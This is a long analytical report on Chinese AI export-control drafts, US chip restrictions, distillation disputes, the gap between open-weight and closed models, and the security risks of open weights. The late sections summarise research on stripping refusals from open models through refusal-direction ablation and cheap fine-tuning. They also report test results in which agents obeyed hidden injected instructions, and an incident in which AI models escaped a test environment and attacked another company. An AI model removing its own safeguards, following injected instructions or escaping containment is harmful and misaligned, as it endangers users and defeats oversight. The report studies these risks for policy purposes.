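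The catalogue has two lists, according to *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. Companies may not export technologies on the prohibited list and need a licence to export those on the restricted list. The ministries have revised the lists several times since 2001. In 2020 they added recommendation algorithms while Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, which gave Beijing a say in the sale. In July 2025 they added methods of making lithium-ion batteries, an industry that China leads.

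The draft would prohibit exports of:

- AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code;
- models that provide services after training on China's "core data";
- high-performance agents built specially or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

It would restrict AI-assisted discovery of software flaws, models trained on "important data", and the core technology of the most powerful models and agents. It would also cover the design of AI chips and the high-speed links that join them in large computing clusters. The different treatment of the two hacking technologies makes sense because a bank can use a tool that finds flaws to repair its own systems, whereas code that keeps changing its form to avoid detection has few legitimate uses.

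"Core" and "important" are legal categories from China's data security rules. Core data concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods and major public interests. Important data is a wider category, covering information that could endanger things such as national security, economic stability or public health if somebody leaked or altered it. The draft's export controls would not depend on a model's size. If a grid operator trained a small model on detailed maps of its network, someone could extract parts of those maps by questioning it skilfully, so the draft would control the model's export even if it ran on a laptop.

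The draft sets performance thresholds for agents. For example, it would restrict planning technology if an agent can break a job into at least 20 steps with 80 per cent accuracy and complete 90 per cent of them. Other thresholds apply to systems in which at least 60 agents work together or an agent can choose among at least 200 outside tools. Ordinary office software may soon reach such levels. MOFCOM's spokesperson promised that the ministries would remove technologies from the catalogue as they became outdated.

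The spokesperson said the revision was routine and not aimed at any particular country, and that all major economies have export controls of some kind. Analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) gave another reason. They said China used to depend mainly on imported technology but now also exports its own, so it has more to protect.

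### Three tests for a powerful model

The core technology of a large model falls on the restricted list if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 FLOP;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

The compute figure matches the one in the American AI Diffusion Rule. The size test would cover many models that the compute test misses, because of how Chinese developers build them.

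Imagine a model with 2.5 trillion parameters. Like most large Chinese models, it has a "mixture-of-experts" design, which means that it processes each token (a word or part of a word) with only a few of its many sections. Only 50 billion parameters are active at a time. Its developer trains it on 40 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. The total is therefore about

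6 × 50 billion × 40 trillion = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is roughly an eighth of the compute threshold. The developer would need more than 330 trillion tokens to reach the threshold with the same design. But the model has more than 2 trillion parameters, so the draft would restrict it anyway. A model a fifth of the size, with 500 billion parameters, all of them active, would exceed the compute threshold because it would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train on the same data.

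Nanfengchuang names three current Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but the magazine places it in the world's top ten.

The number of parameters is easy to check, but it is a rough measure of what a model can do, since a developer can add many sections that each do little. The ranking is harder to apply because it depends on other companies. A model in eighth place would drop out of the top ten if three rivals overtook it, even if the model itself hadn't changed. Different tests also produce different rankings, and the spokesperson did not name one for companies to use. Yuyuan Tantian praised the draft's numerical limits because they spare companies from guessing what regulators want. That is fair for the limits on compute and size, but a developer that came ninth on one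 list and fourteenth on another would still have to guess which list regulators would use.

### Using a model and holding a copy

Even a restricted model would not always need an export licence. The spokesperson explained that the main question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A bank in Jakarta that sends questions to a model over the internet receives answers, while the technology stays with the Chinese provider. If the provider installs the model on the bank's own servers, the technology has moved. The developer of the imaginary 2.5-trillion-parameter model, assuming its training used no core or important data, would face these rules:

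| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Offers the model abroad through an API, app, website or online software | No export licence |
| Puts a lightweight version on customers' own devices | No export licence |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Automatic licence |
| Runs the model in its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence, which the authorities can refuse |

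Weights that are already public when the rules take effect would fall outside them altogether.

The Chinese draft is more permissive about remote use than the American order of June 2026, which treated a foreigner's use of Anthropic's models as an export. The state loses little control by exempting remote use, since a Chinese provider can close a foreign account at any time. But a foreign rival could still distil a restricted model through an API.

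The treatment of open weights is harder to explain as a way of keeping control. A developer would need an ordinary licence to install a closed model on one guarded server in Jakarta, but could get an automatic licence to release the same model's weights publicly. The AI Diffusion Rule contained a similar oddity. China's arises because it uses the same catalogue to protect technology and promote open source. Competitors cannot already study the methods behind closed models, while open models attract the foreign users Beijing wants.

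Automatic licences would also apply to Chinese chip designs sent abroad for manufacture, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) adds that the controls would generally not cover products made with the listed technologies.

Members of WAICO would get "more convenience and support" for technology they need for capacity building, sharing and joint rule-making. Yuyuan Tantian's main argument for the Chinese approach was that China controls the act of exporting, whereas the United States sorts countries by how sensitive they are and forms exclusive groups of allies. Favouring WAICO members does not fit easily with this argument, because it also distinguishes between countries. China can reply that any willing government may join, which is not true of the American-led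 groups, but a government that stays out would still get less favourable treatment.

### DeepSeek and MiniMax register

The registration duty took effect on 16 October and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. A company must register before it exports any of the 40 technologies, even if the export had already begun by that date. The duty applies when the company:

- transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling a patent;
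- licenses technology in China for use abroad;
- passes to a foreign owner or controller along with its technology;
- receives a notice from MOFCOM requiring it to register.

The change-of-control rule would have covered a sale like Manus's if the company had stayed in China. The fourth lets MOFCOM act on cases the ministries did not foresee.

Companies must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. If it is, they must use a government website to report the names of the exporter and recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected price. The announcement sets no waiting period and does not require approval, so for now companies only have to inform the government. The spokesperson said the requirement was meant to show how much demand there is for such exports and to guard against risks.

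On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another large Chinese developer, had registered and then completed their open-source release and licensing for use abroad. English-language coverage made this sound like official permission. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) translated the post as saying the companies had "obtained" rights to do so, but the Chinese text describes formalities followed by a release. Neither company had replied to requests for comment.

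People outside China were already using DeepSeek's models before the registrations, as *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) pointed out. The registrations mattered in practice because an open release seems to count as licensing technology for use abroad, since the licence allows foreigners to use the model. Developers therefore have to report a new release of listed technology before they publish it, so the government learns about the release before it becomes irreversible.

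### Whether large open releases will continue

The proposal alarmed many people who build on Chinese models. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), described fears that Beijing might "pull the plug" on tools that start-ups and research institutions depend on. She concluded that Beijing is making clear that it can stop the outflow, though it is not doing so now.

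As drafted, the rules would allow large open releases to continue. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reported that models developers have already published stay outside the controls and that future open releases can get automatic licences. Kimi K3 and the open version of Qwen3.8-Max would therefore be exempt despite their size. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so Baidu could not use the exemption for public technology. Developers kept publishing after the announcement. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available for download by 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian named only DeepSeek and MiniMax as having registered, so it is unclear whether Z.ai registered or whether its model met any of the tests.

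The better reason for concern is that the terms could easily change. The spokesperson said that an automatic licence would "basically" let a company export as soon as it reports, and "basically" allows for exceptions. MOFCOM could later withdraw the automatic licence from the strongest models without changing the rest of the system. Before October, officials would have needed a special order or private pressure to stop a release, but under the new catalogue they could do so by taking longer to process a form.

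The scope of the prohibited list is also unclear. One of the lawyers told Yuyuan Tantian that companies could not export prohibited technologies at all, so an automatic licence would presumably not help with them. The list includes malicious code generation, which many general-purpose models can do if their safeguards fail. A ban covering only tools made for that purpose would hardly affect open releases, but one that also covered general models above a certain level of skill could keep a Chinese equivalent of Mythos from ever becoming an open-weight model. The spokesperson's answers do not settle which models the ban covers, and the lawyers said they now want clearer guidance on how to apply the rules.

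Yuyuan Tantian also offered a principled defence of continued openness. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, but testing one for dangers takes far fewer. If the weights are public, researchers and governments everywhere can look for problems and build safety tools, so a few leading companies need not be the only judges of what is safe. This is a good argument for letting outsiders examine a model, but a weaker one for publishing the weights first, because researchers who find a serious danger cannot take the model back from those who want to exploit it. A developer could give independent testers access before release, though the advance notice China now requires would leave time for that only if officials chose to ask for it.

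The comment period closed on 15 November. The ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue by early December, and their announcement set no deadline. Their previous revision, on battery technology, took about six and a half months from the draft in January 2025 to the final version in July. At the same pace, the AI controls would take effect around the end of April 2027. For now, the registration duty remains in force, and the thresholds, bans and automatic licences are still proposals.

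## Whether American restrictions slow Chinese developers

American restrictions cost chipmakers sales in China, require cloud companies to investigate their customers, and make foreign buyers wonder whether Washington will cut them off too. These drawbacks are worth accepting only if the restrictions keep Chinese developers behind for long enough to matter. In early December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best American model sold to the public. The debate is over whether the gap would be smaller without the restrictions and whether it will last.

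Supporters of the controls predict that they will delay Chinese developers, because a laboratory with fewer chips runs fewer experiments, trains large models less often and has less computing left over for customers. Opponents predict that China will learn to do without American chips. When Chinese buyers preferred Nvidia, Huawei had few customers to fund its next chip or report faults, and the controls have brought it more. Nvidia stood to earn money from sales to China, and Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said in April that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

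Both predictions can be right, because they concern different periods. Kyle Chan took roughly this position in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), his testimony to a House committee on 16 April, which the Brookings Institution published. He thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking over the medium and long term. He would keep controls on military technology and the most advanced chips, and put most of the effort into American AI itself.

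Chan also questions the value of a short lead. He says Chinese policymakers care less about building the most capable model than about getting AI into factories, hospitals and robots. A three-month lead may matter a great deal to a bank repairing its software before attackers get an equally strong model, but it will make little difference to a carmaker that needs a cheap, reliable model for its assembly line.

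### What China may buy and what arrives

The Commerce Department approved about 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November. That was about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to send (Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026)). AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

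Many of these chips never reached mainland China, in large part because Beijing has restricted imports of Nvidia's H200. It wants to reduce dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies want more computing power. In August it was issuing import licences case by case and required each company to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong waiting for approval, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

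On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer sending licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had no current plans to resume. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the previous quarter. Kress did not explain the decision, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

A Chinese laboratory's shortage of chips today may therefore be due to American export controls or Chinese import limits. Attributing the whole shortage to the American controls overstates their effect. Still, Beijing might be less keen to protect Huawei's market if it could rely on American supplies, so the controls probably contribute to the import limits.

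### Computing rented abroad

Chinese developers have also rented American chips located in other countries. The Commerce Department's rule of 19 November 2026 is meant to stop large-scale rentals of this kind. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) estimates that the rule's licensing threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of the newer B200s.

At 40 per cent of 10^15 operations a second each, 750 H100s perform 3 × 10^17 useful operations a second. That is enough to estimate how long a training run would take:

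- DeepSeek's V3, at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, would take almost four months.
- A model with 50 billion active parameters and 40 trillion tokens of training data, at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, would take about 15 months.
- A run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than ten years.

The limit leaves room for fine-tuning and for models as strong as those that surprised people in early 2025, but hardly for a new frontier model. A developer would gain little by splitting a training run among several small data centres, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and the rule counts data centres as one if their operators link them to share work.

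Morrison Foerster notes other steps the department has taken to prevent evasion. The licence requirement can apply when a data centre changes customers long after it bought the chips. The rule also extends chip licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the department sees a risk of diversion, but it exempts qualifying American companies. Existing data centres have a 90-day grace period, which ends on 17 February 2027.

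Moonshot has the most to lose, because it rents computing abroad to train its models. Cornelißen cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive for Kimi K3. People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the interval between its major releases could grow from six months to 12 or more if it lost all overseas computing. That would delay Kimi K4 until about the middle of 2027. According to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026), the company has been looking for more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

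Z.ai is already behind schedule on GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters. It had planned to release the model in November, then hoped to finish by the end of the year. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), one of Reuters' sources said the new rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

These reports are the most direct evidence that American measures cause delays, but the evidence is not yet strong. The sources are anonymous, and developers everywhere miss launch dates. The rule took effect in the month Z.ai had planned to release its model, so it hardly explains why training was unfinished. Moonshot's forecast of 12 months assumes a complete cut-off, but the rule permits smaller amounts of computing and lets data centres apply for licences to provide more.

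Shortages also push developers to use computing power more efficiently. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which builds on a model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two or three trillion. Chan describes similar work at DeepSeek, which cut the computation needed to process long texts, and at Alibaba and Moonshot, which store each model parameter in only four bits. Such methods reduce the harm from controls but are unlikely to eliminate it, because American developers can also read the published methods and apply them with more chips.

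### How much China can make for itself

Chinese chips made up nearly 41 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025, and about half of those came from Huawei, according to figures from the research firm IDC that Chan gave Congress. Nvidia had held at least 90 per cent before 2023. In September 2026 Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said the company's Ascend chips now outsold Nvidia's in China, though Huawei conceded that Nvidia's share was hard to measure (ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026)). Some analysts expect domestic suppliers to reach 90 per cent, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

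Market share is a poor measure of China's self-reliance in chips. The American and Chinese governments have kept so many American chips out of China that Huawei could lead the market and still leave much of the demand unmet. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that at its September conference Huawei brought forward the training version of its Ascend 960 by nine months but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand.

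Chan expected Huawei to make 750,000 units of its main new chip, the Ascend 950PR, in 2026, and Cambricon, another Chinese company, planned to deliver 500,000 AI chips. By Huawei's published specifications, a 950PR performs about half as many eight-bit operations a second as an H200. Huawei's output for the year would therefore equal about 375,000 H200s, well below the 600,000 waiting in Hong Kong, which Beijing was holding back.

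Manufacturing is the main bottleneck. Chinese factories cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that the Dutch company ASML makes for printing the finest circuits. They have to print the pattern in several passes on older equipment, which spoils more chips and raises the cost of the rest. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of such a machine, but commercial use is probably years away. In the meantime, factories linked to Huawei and the foundries SMIC and Hua Hong aim to increase advanced production from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within one or two years. (A wafer is the silicon disc from which a factory cuts many chips.)

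American controls on chips help Huawei by giving it customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia, but controls on chipmaking equipment limit how many of them it can supply. Opponents of the controls are right that China is becoming more self-reliant, but China had already set a goal in 2014 of leading the chip industry by 2030, eight years before the 2022 chip controls. Chan argues that American measures turned this existing ambition into an urgent national programme. No one knows how much of the progress China would have made without them.

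### The dispute over distillation

Even complete control over chips would not stop a Chinese developer from learning from American models' answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Constantin reports that in September Anthropic tied more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot. OpenAI has alleged that users linked to Moonshot tried to extract the reasoning that OpenAI's models go through before answering. Chan told Congress that Google DeepMind had documented similar campaigns.

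Identifying the people behind an account is difficult. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and since September 2025 it has refused companies elsewhere that are majority-owned by Chinese companies. Chinese researchers get around such limits through overseas proxies, which pass on their requests and hide where they come from. Anthropic said in February that it had traced the campaigns using IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and information from other companies. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This evidence sounds fairly convincing, but the public has seen only Anthropic's description of it, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

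MacCarthy (2026) writes in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that Chinese authorities long tolerated the proxies. By July they had told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, saying that security flaws allowed American surveillance of users. If people obey, the order will also reduce distillation, which Anthropic has itself been trying to reduce.

DeepSeek's denial was more specific than the Chinese government's general one. It told reviewers of its R1 paper, which the journal *Nature* published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though R1's base model had trained on web pages that probably included some AI-written text. Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters about the November report.

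Developers also routinely use distillation to train smaller, cheaper versions of their largest models, and DeepSeek's licence for R1 invited others to do the same. The dispute is about permission, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use answers to build competing models. Taking a company's internal files is a different kind of act, and those files can reveal things that a chatbot's answers do not, such as how the company designs its chips or organises its data centres. In October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions over trade secrets taken from Google.

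In January 2025 DeepSeek tested how much ability a developer can transfer this way. It trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 32 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own R1 model. The smaller model then solved 72.6 per cent of the problems on a hard mathematics competition, against 79.8 per cent for R1. The same Qwen model solved only 47 per cent when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead, without R1's examples.

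So distillation can cheaply transfer most of a narrow skill, at least when the student model is trained on the teacher model's full reasoning. That helps explain why anyone would try to extract the reasoning that OpenAI hides. It also makes 23 million exchanges look like a lot, almost 29 times the number of examples DeepSeek used. But an exchange is not necessarily a training example, and some of Moonshot's engineers may simply have been using Claude to write code.

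Distillation does not replace the rest of training. If each of the 23 million answers were 2,000 tokens long, they would total 46 billion tokens, about a thousandth of a 40-trillion-token training set. Distillation still requires a strong base model, and someone has to pay for the computing to train it. Chan thinks distillation improves a model only to a limited extent and does not fully explain Chinese progress. He points to methods in Chinese companies' papers that American researchers recognise as real innovations.

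The Reuters account suggests that distillation nevertheless saves time. A person familiar with Moonshot said that safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed the company's work, and one of the sources on Z.ai partly blamed such safeguards for the delay to GLM-5.5. Moonshot reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's models instead. One company's safeguards may do little more than shift the copying to a competitor's models unless American developers act together. Chan reported in April that they had begun sharing information for this purpose.

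### How far behind Chinese models are

The most recent measurement is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka. He used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led overall with 368. An earlier version of Fable had reached Kimi's level 93 days before.

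The measured lag depends on whether one uses the date a model's weights were released or the date its developer began selling access. The lag was only 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Moonshot had begun selling access to the model on 23 October (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Using that date gives a lag of 52 days, which is the better measure of what Chinese developers can build, as opposed to what the public can download.

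Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. For example, Anthropic announced Mythos in April but released Fable 5, a public version of it, in June. If the April model was already as strong, the public release date understates Anthropic's lead at that point by about two months.

Other researchers have measured the gap differently. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into its own index. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks every open-weight model that beat all earlier ones. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* scores that model on ten tests, including programming, scientific problems and office work. The first three compare open-weight models from any country with closed ones.

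| Source | Gap between open-weight and closed models | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | 93 days on 3 December 2026 | Omits private models |
| Epoch AI | Four months on average since January 2026 | An average hides changes after each release |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones | Only 17 tests and about 110 results |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | 2–3.5 months recently, nearly 10 in December 2024 | Depends on one combined score |
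| Artificial Analysis | 55 points for Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, against 58 for the best American model | A snapshot that newer models soon overtake |

The difference between public and private tests is the best reason to distrust the smaller estimates of the gap. Developers can prepare their models for public questions, or include them in the training data by accident, and the models then score better than they would on unfamiliar work. If open-weight developers do this more than closed ones, public tests understate the gap. Private test results suggest it could be about twice as wide as public tests indicate.

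A single release can also change the measured gap by months. DeepSeek's V3 was nearly ten months behind in December 2024, while its R1, released a month later, was 130 days behind by Raschka's count. A forecast based on V3 would have been very different from one based on R1. Epoch AI's estimate of the average gap has grown from three months to four, which is too small a change to credit to any particular policy.

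### What would show that the controls work

None of these figures shows how far behind Chinese developers would be without the controls. Chan gives several other reasons why they trail, including money. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, attributes the long-term gap more to economics than to ability. Closed models earn revenue that pays for the next model, and feedback from their users may help train it.

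Amazon can buy as many American chips as it can afford, and its Ergo is the best American open-weight model. Yet Raschka found Ergo 177 days behind the closed frontier in December, almost twice as far as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A developer can evidently fall behind without export controls. This doesn't show that the controls have no effect on Moonshot, because Amazon may have less reason than Moonshot to give away its best work.

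The steady gap fits two explanations. The controls may be holding Chinese developers back by a few months. Or the developers may be reproducing others' advances through published methods and distillation, in which case they would trail by a few months with or without more chips. Supporters of the controls can also argue that the restrictions have never been tight. Chan lists smuggling and overseas computing among the ways Chinese developers have kept up, so their success so far does not show what stricter enforcement would do.

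The controls may also have effects that rankings don't show. A developer can score well by concentrating its scarce chips on one excellent model, but then have too few left to serve many customers or run experiments.

The rule on overseas computing should provide a better test in 2027. Moonshot trains on rented foreign chips, while Z.ai has partly switched on its own data centre with Chinese chips. Both face the same safeguards against distillation, so if the loss of rented computing matters, Moonshot should fall further behind than Z.ai after the February deadline, and K4 should arrive around mid-year or later. If K4 comes out early in 2027 and is only the usual two or three months behind, the case for the rule will look weak.

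The experiment will be imperfect because Z.ai may also lose some overseas computing, and the Commerce Department could grant so many licences that little would change. Researchers would also need private tests, because a developer could hide a delay by preparing for the public ones.

Confirming the prediction about self-reliance would require a Chinese developer to train a model entirely on Chinese chips and release it no further behind the American frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro was. If several developers did so, and Chinese factories could make enough chips to serve the models' users, withholding American chips would no longer give Washington much leverage over Chinese AI.

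## The security risks of open-weight models and the talks on misuse

In November 2026 Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, now the leading open-weight model. The company had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training, because it can do very little about misuse once the weights are public. People in both countries disagree about whether developers should publish such strong models. The American and Chinese governments began formal talks on the dangers of AI in September, but they have set aside the question of who may use whose models.

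### Why released weights are hard to control

A developer that sells API access can filter a criminal's requests, close the account, give its records to the police and quickly change the model if someone bypasses its safeguards. Once a criminal has downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of this and has no record of what the model produces. If a gang uses an open-weight model to write ransomware, investigators may never identify the model.

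Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the safeguards trained into the model. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, did this to 13 open chat models, including versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. They gave each model harmful and harmless requests and recorded its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Subtracting the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones gave a direction, r, that marked a request as one to refuse. The researchers then removed that component from each activation x:

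x′ = x − (r · x) r, where r has length one.

After this edit, the models answered most harmful requests, and their scores on ordinary tests hardly changed. The method needs no further training. Fine-tuning also works and is cheap. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) used one GPU and less than $200 to reduce that model's refusals to about 1 per cent on their tests.

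DeepSeek accepts much of this argument even though it publishes its models' weights. In its *Nature* paper of September 2025, the company acknowledged that users could trick R1 into producing dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives, and that fine-tuning could undo a public model's protections. It rated R1's safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's. R1 was safer with the filter that DeepSeek runs on its own service, but people who download the weights have to build their own filter, which criminals won't do.

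Chinese officials also worry about this. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese experts drew up in September 2025 under the direction of the internet regulator, warned that open models could make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. The Chinese legal experts who met in May 2026 went further and proposed withholding the most sensitive frontier models from public release.

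In the United States, some of the most serious warnings have come from biologists. At a 2023 hackathon, Kevin Esvelt of MIT and his colleagues asked participants to use two versions of Llama 2 to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The ordinary version usually refused. The other, which the researchers had fine-tuned to remove its safeguards, gave some participants nearly all the key information they needed.

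### Who gains from open release

Esvelt's hackathon had no comparison group working with only a search engine, so it could not measure how much the model added to what was already available. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) found this gap in much of the research on misuse. They argued that researchers should measure marginal risk, the extra harm an open model makes possible compared with existing tools, including closed models. The NTIA, an American agency, took a similar view in July 2024. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights at that time and advised the government to keep monitoring what the models could do.

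Defenders can also use open models. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, cited the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI models that had escaped their test environment. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to stop the attack. Xie told Newsweek that "open source and openness do not create insecurity" (ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026)).

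The example does not prove that much. Hugging Face could use the model in an emergency without anyone's permission and give it attack code that a closed service might have refused to process, but an attacker would value the same freedom. Xie's point about closed models is stronger, since keeping the weights secret did not stop OpenAI's models from getting out and hacking another company.

Open release matters most to defenders who haven't been approved to use restricted models. An American bank on a list of trusted partners could use Mythos to look for flaws in its software months before attackers had anything similar, while a hospital in Nairobi had to wait. When a comparable open-weight model appears, the hospital gets it on the same day as the attackers, which is late but better than not getting it at all. The hospital still has to find the chips and staff to use the model, and a well-funded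 attacker will probably do so faster.

Publishing weights also lets outsiders examine a model without the developer's help. Arditi and colleagues could not have found the refusal direction through an API, because an API returns answers but not activations. Their discovery is useful to criminals, but it also showed developers that a common kind of safety training was fragile.

The argument about power also has supporters in both countries. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in 2024 that open source would keep a small number of companies from controlling AI. In September 2026 the Communist Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, accused the United States of seeking a monopoly over the industry under the guise of fighting distillation. AsiaOne's *AI is not a 'monopoly of great powers', China's top newspaper says* (2026) reports that the newspaper said Washington's position amounted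 to a "double standard", arguing that American companies distil Chinese models and describe that as normal practice.

Washington's order of June 2026, which cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models, made this argument much easier to believe. But Zuckerberg had already become more cautious by July 2025, when he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open sourced as models approached superintelligence. Someone can reasonably support open release for today's models and oppose it for stronger ones, because users could do more harm with a stronger model and the developer can't take it back after release.

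### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to publish a strong model with less hacking ability. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that removing cyberattack material from training cut Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Its predecessor had scored 33 per cent.

Moonshot's precaution doubled the share of tasks that the new model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. Without it, the new model would have scored 57.5 points higher than the old one, so the precaution removed only about a sixth of the gain. The new model is still far more useful than the old one to someone who wants to break into computers.

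Hacking ability is hard to remove from a model because much of hacking is ordinary programming. To find a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, predict where it might fail and test the prediction, and it uses the same skills to repair software. A developer can delete attack manuals from the training data, but removing those skills would make the model much less useful.

Filtering training data seems to work better against dangerous facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. Filtering did not reduce the models' ability in other subjects, and they resisted relearning the removed material through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information included in its prompt, and an agent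 with web search could find some of that information by itself. The models tested were also far smaller than Kimi.

OpenAI took a different precaution before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, as an attacker might. Even then it did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and it added at most a little to what existing open-weight models could do in biology. Testing an altered model makes sense because some people who get the weights will want to alter them, and tests of only the published version could miss what the model can do after those changes.

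However, the comparison with existing open models has the weakness that if every developer may publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last, the total danger can grow a good deal without any single release looking reckless. Kimi's jump from 33 to 81 per cent was large, even after Moonshot's precaution.

### Testing Chinese models for safety and censorship

In September 2025, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. In one test, the researchers hid malicious instructions in material that an AI agent would read while working for a user. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on the American frontier models. In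 simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and passed on users' passwords.

R1-0528 also complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI belongs to the department that promotes American AI exports, and the models it tested are now more than a year old. Still, it is hard to attribute such large differences to the choice of questions. They may have more to do with how much work each company put into safety than with open weights, since gpt-oss also has open weights.

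The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory was less alarmed. In July 2025 it tested leading models from several countries and found none that crossed even its early-warning line for hacking, though it could not rule this out for biological and chemical risks. The tests predate models like Mythos and Kimi K3.1 Pro, so they do not show how capable those models are at hacking.

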